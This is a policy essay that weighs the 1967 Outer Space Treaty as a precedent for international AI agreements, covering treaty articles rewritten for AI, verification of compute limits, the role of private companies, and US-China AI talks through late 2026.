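Harding and Ferguson disagree about who should have the technology. Ferguson thinks companies should never have offered these models to the public as chatbots, so he would count it as a success if two powers kept the strongest ones from everyone else. Harding would see this as close to the outcome she fears, in which the middle powers depend on two suppliers. The disagreement is largely about how dangerous wide access is. If Ferguson is right that criminals could use such models to design biological weapons or attack a national payments system, spreading the benefits as Harding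 hopes would require firmer limits than a general commitment to peaceful use.

### Four articles rewritten for AI

The rules below illustrate how four of the treaty's articles might read if negotiators rewrote them for AI with as few changes as possible. Harding did not propose them.

- Article I: All states may develop and use AI, and shall do so for the benefit of all countries.
- Article IV: No state shall deploy an AI system capable of mass destruction. States shall use jointly run AI research centres only for peaceful purposes.
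- Article VI: Each state is responsible for the AI activities of its companies, and shall authorise and continually supervise them.
- Article IX: A state that expects a new AI system to interfere harmfully with other countries' activities shall consult them before training or releasing it.

Governments could probably agree to the second half of Article I easily, because "benefit" is as vague here as it was in 1967. The right to develop AI would be harder to agree on. A country can explore space without using anyone else's property, but developing AI requires advanced chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China. The article would either conflict with those restrictions or give China a right it could not fully use.

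The wording of Article VI transfers easily to AI, but the responsible state is harder to identify because a company may train a model in one country and sell it in another, and someone in a third may modify a downloaded copy.

Applied to AI, Article IX would require governments to predict harm before training, when developers may not yet know what a model will be able to do. Consultation could also reveal secrets. Hatz describes a study of American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety, which found that cooperating on complex technologies required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

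An AI version of Article IV would be the hardest to define. A nuclear warhead is a particular kind of object, but whether an AI system is "capable of mass destruction" depends on what people could do with it. The same model can find software flaws for attackers and for the engineers who patch them. "Deploy" would be almost as hard to define, because negotiators would have to decide whether the ban began when a state trained a model, ran it inside a laboratory or connected it to a weapon. Even "in orbit" proved ambiguous when the Soviet Union tested a weapon that would complete only part of an orbit. A ban on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons would be much easier to write, and it would leave nearly all other uses of AI unrestricted.

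## Where the comparison with AI strains

Washington and Beijing would give up little by banning AI systems that decide to launch nuclear weapons, because neither seems to want such a system. The countries that agreed to ban bombs in orbit gave up little for much the same reason. Most of the limits on AI that people argue about would require governments and companies to give up far more.

### What each side gives up

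The superpowers could do without orbital bombs because they had missiles on the ground, but AI has no such substitute. A model that can find flaws in software is valuable to armies and spy agencies, and the company that built it can also sell it to everyone else. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Donald Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

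Mistrust makes restraint even harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since holding back alone could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. In 1962, this worry did not stop the United States from announcing unilaterally that it had no plans for orbital weapons.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a much more demanding promise by China and the NATO countries to cap the computing power used to train any one model. Finke assumes that governments willing to sign would rate the danger of AI about as highly as governments in the 1960s rated the danger of nuclear war. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war.

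Chesterman doubts that anyone in power feels this way about AI. He points out that when Eisenhower spoke to the UN about atomic energy in 1953, people were still living with the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In January 2026, Chesterman saw no threat from AI comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and no evidence of harm as visceral. Models such as Mythos have since made the danger more concrete, though software flaws are much less frightening than the destruction of a city.

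Harding's best reply is that AI may have its own equivalent of the orbital bomb. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* names two dangers that might qualify, AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to develop and AI that escapes human control. It argues from the history of arms control that extreme shared risks can lead even rivals to cooperate. The reply works well for narrow promises but less well for loss of control, because reducing that risk may require a government to develop its best models more slowly, which Trump did not want to do.

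### Who holds the technology

In 1967 the American and Soviet governments controlled nearly all the rockets that could reach orbit. France, nearly the only exception, had launched a small satellite of its own in 1965. Private companies now build most advanced AI. Chesterman cites a Stanford index that tracked dozens of significant models in 2022, all but three from industry. In 2021, he adds, the US government set aside $1.5 billion for non-military academic research on AI, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone.

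Chesterman suggests that the most important divide in AI may be between governments and companies rather than between the United States and China. This partly explains his doubts about Harding's choice of cases, which he calls "curious examples" for a book that argues for giving the public more say over technology. Private interests now drive space exploration, and Elon Musk, who dominates the American programme, is also a leading figure in AI. Chesterman has similar doubts about her other two cases, because reproductive rights are among the most divisive issues in American politics and the openness of the internet helped companies build surveillance tools. He thinks water systems and the electricity grid would have been better examples of technology spread for everyone's benefit.

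Musk's later success does not change what happened in 1967, so it does not undermine Harding's modest conclusion. Her stronger conclusion is more vulnerable, because it depends on early principles continuing to guide a technology after companies have taken it over.

Harding conceded part of this in 2020, when she wrote that the abilities of SpaceX and Blue Origin "are not accounted for" in the treaty. This misdescribes the text, because Article VI requires states to supervise their private operators. The drafters also knew of one such operator, since NASA had launched Telstar, a communications satellite owned by the telephone company AT&T, in 1962. But they did not foresee how large and powerful such companies would become. Harding was more accurate when she wrote that the treaty does not deal with companies buying and selling assets.

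The duty to supervise has not guaranteed much supervision. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) argues that the US government is giving way to the demands of private launch companies and that NASA risks becoming "a mere contracts manager". The United States accounted for more than half of all launches to low orbit in 2025, so lax US supervision affects everyone.

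Harding would still do better to withdraw her remark about companies, because Article VI is one of the most useful precedents in the treaty. The article shows that two governments with opposite views of private business could agree that a state answers for its companies. AI companies also need buildings, staff and electricity in some country, which gives that country's government power over them. China used this power between 2020 and 2023, when it broke up the internet company Alibaba into six units and its wider crackdown cut the value of technology shares by trillions of dollars. Chesterman doubts that Washington or Brussels would accept such costs.

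Another possibility is to bring the companies into the agreement, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Their "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set and enforce common standards. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, since governments might pay more for approved systems and keep outsiders out of valuable markets. The UN would be poorly suited to hosting such an arrangement. Chesterman notes that its first General Assembly resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, only "encourages" the private sector to obey the law.

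### What can be checked

A government cannot easily hide a rocket launch, and radar can track whatever reaches orbit, though it cannot show what is inside. AI development is much harder to observe. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a chatbot or a system for planning air strikes, and the finished model is a file that someone can copy.

Vaynman and Volpe say AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors could not check one without looking into the other, which would expose military and commercial secrets. They would rather make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks that inspectors could verify, than try to control all AI. Their plan would be hard to apply where armed forces buy commercial models.

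Researchers who study verification are more hopeful about very large projects. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many ideal technical checks are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres can often take their place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, sets out six layers of checks for large-scale training and use. Its authors think researchers have proposed plenty of methods but not worked out how to combine them so that they cover each other's weak points.

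Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Finke expects AI to keep improving under a cap on computing power because developers would find better data and algorithms. Finke also assumes that the parties could not shut down each other's data centres, so the main penalty for cheating would be damage to a country's reputation. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice to withdraw, but Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, because one developer has finished a frontier data centre in about that time and an outsider could catch up while the signatories waited to leave.

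Harding can point out that the Outer Space Treaty managed without inspections in orbit, but that worked because there was little to gain by cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when cheating looks worthwhile. It had no formal inspections either, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method, partly to protect companies' confidential information. AI companies would surely object on the same grounds.

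A promise to limit the most capable models would probably be closer to the biological weapons case, because a secret model could be very valuable. Harding's reply is therefore convincing only for promises that nobody would gain much by breaking.

### How early the rules came

The Outer Space Treaty came before the first Moon landing, whereas AI is already widely used in offices, schools and armies. Harding's phrase "blank sheet" therefore sounds odd, and Chesterman calls it an exaggeration. He adds in a footnote that neither space nor AI was ever truly blank.

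He is right that the treaty built on earlier UN resolutions and the test ban, and that AI has many international initiatives, though few countries take part in most of them. A UN advisory body found that the G7 countries had joined all of the most prominent ones, while more than a hundred states had joined none of them.

Chesterman also recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to control at first, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become difficult and expensive.

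The Outer Space Treaty faced both halves of this dilemma, because it came early for the Moon and late for orbit. It set strict rules for the Moon, where no state had a base or a mine to protect, but left alone the spy satellites that both superpowers already relied on. Strict rules on AI are likewise most plausible for systems and uses that nobody depends on yet.

Harding could accept all this and drop the phrase about a blank sheet without weakening her argument. The treaty's gradual history is a better precedent for the small steps she recommended in 2023 than a fresh start would be.

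### The treaty since 1967

How much Harding can learn from the treaty also depends on how well it has worked. It now has 118 parties, including nearly every country that can launch a satellite, and there is no public evidence that any state has stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. Barentine and Venkatesan suggest that major powers may already be doing so, but admit that this is "speculative at best".

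The treaty has done much less to stop other weapons. The Soviet Union test-fired a cannon from a space station in the 1970s. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007, as did India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. These tests scattered debris that can damage other countries' spacecraft, but Article IV does not forbid them. In 2022 the UN called for an end to such destructive tests in a non-binding resolution.

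A more serious dispute began in February 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Vladimir Putin denied it. In April the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution.

Building such a weapon on the ground would not break Article IV, but putting it into orbit with a warhead would. The dispute matters for Harding's argument because an orbital bomb may be more useful to a state now than it was in 1967. It was a poor way to attack a city then, but today one explosion could disable large numbers of the satellites that armies and economies depend on. If the American account is correct, the ban faces a harder test than it did in the 1960s.

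The treaty also leaves unclear whether a company may own the ice or metal it extracts from the Moon, although Article II forbids states to claim territory there. The United States decided in 2015 that its companies may. It has since promoted its reading of the treaty through the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for lunar exploration that 76 countries have signed, though China and Russia have not.

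In October 2026 the space lawyer Michelle Hanlon argued that the treaty is too vague for the present race to the Moon (*Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). It requires states to act with "due regard" for others but gives no clear standard for it. She warned that the first country to reach the ice at the Moon's south pole could tell rivals to stay 30 kilometres away because their landings would kick up dust, and so control the site without formally claiming it. She also worries about crowding in orbit, where China has applied to launch 200,000 satellites and Rwanda 280,000.

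Harding anticipated some of these problems in her 2020 post. She listed space debris, the spread of private satellites, the American plan for a Space Force and British preparations for "satellite wars" as matters the treaty could not help with. She argued that failing to predict every problem did not make the effort pointless.

Barentine and Venkatesan reach a similar view, though they are much gloomier about the treaty. They call it a weak instrument with no real means of enforcement, but still consider it the best option so far. The treaty's record gives mixed support to Harding's preference for short agreements. Its most specific prohibition has apparently held for almost sixty years, but that prohibition also required the least of the superpowers. Governments still argue over what its broad principles mean, and they could easily do the same with a short AI agreement made up mainly of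 principles.

### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Dealings between the US and Chinese governments directly test Harding's claim that rivals can set limits while they compete. They held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the superpowers' 1963 statements on nuclear weapons in space, this was a declaration of intent without inspections, and it ruled out something neither side seemed to want.

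In September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept their restrictions on chip exports out of the talks. Days later, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces, but Wu found no major breakthroughs.

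The White House called its dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference may be harmless, but it would matter if the two countries had to define which systems a rule covered.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

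The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list drawn up by a machine, and Bessent's description doesn't explain how either country would check on the other.

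These steps are good evidence for Harding's view that competition and cooperation can coexist. The two governments set up a dialogue while one was restricting the other's access to chips, much as the superpowers negotiated over space while racing to the Moon. But the closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It helped them avoid a misunderstanding without requiring either side to give up a weapon. The test ban followed within weeks, but the Outer Space Treaty came more than three years later.

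Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida. The alert channel will be useful only if the two sides agree on what counts as an incident and are willing to report their own.
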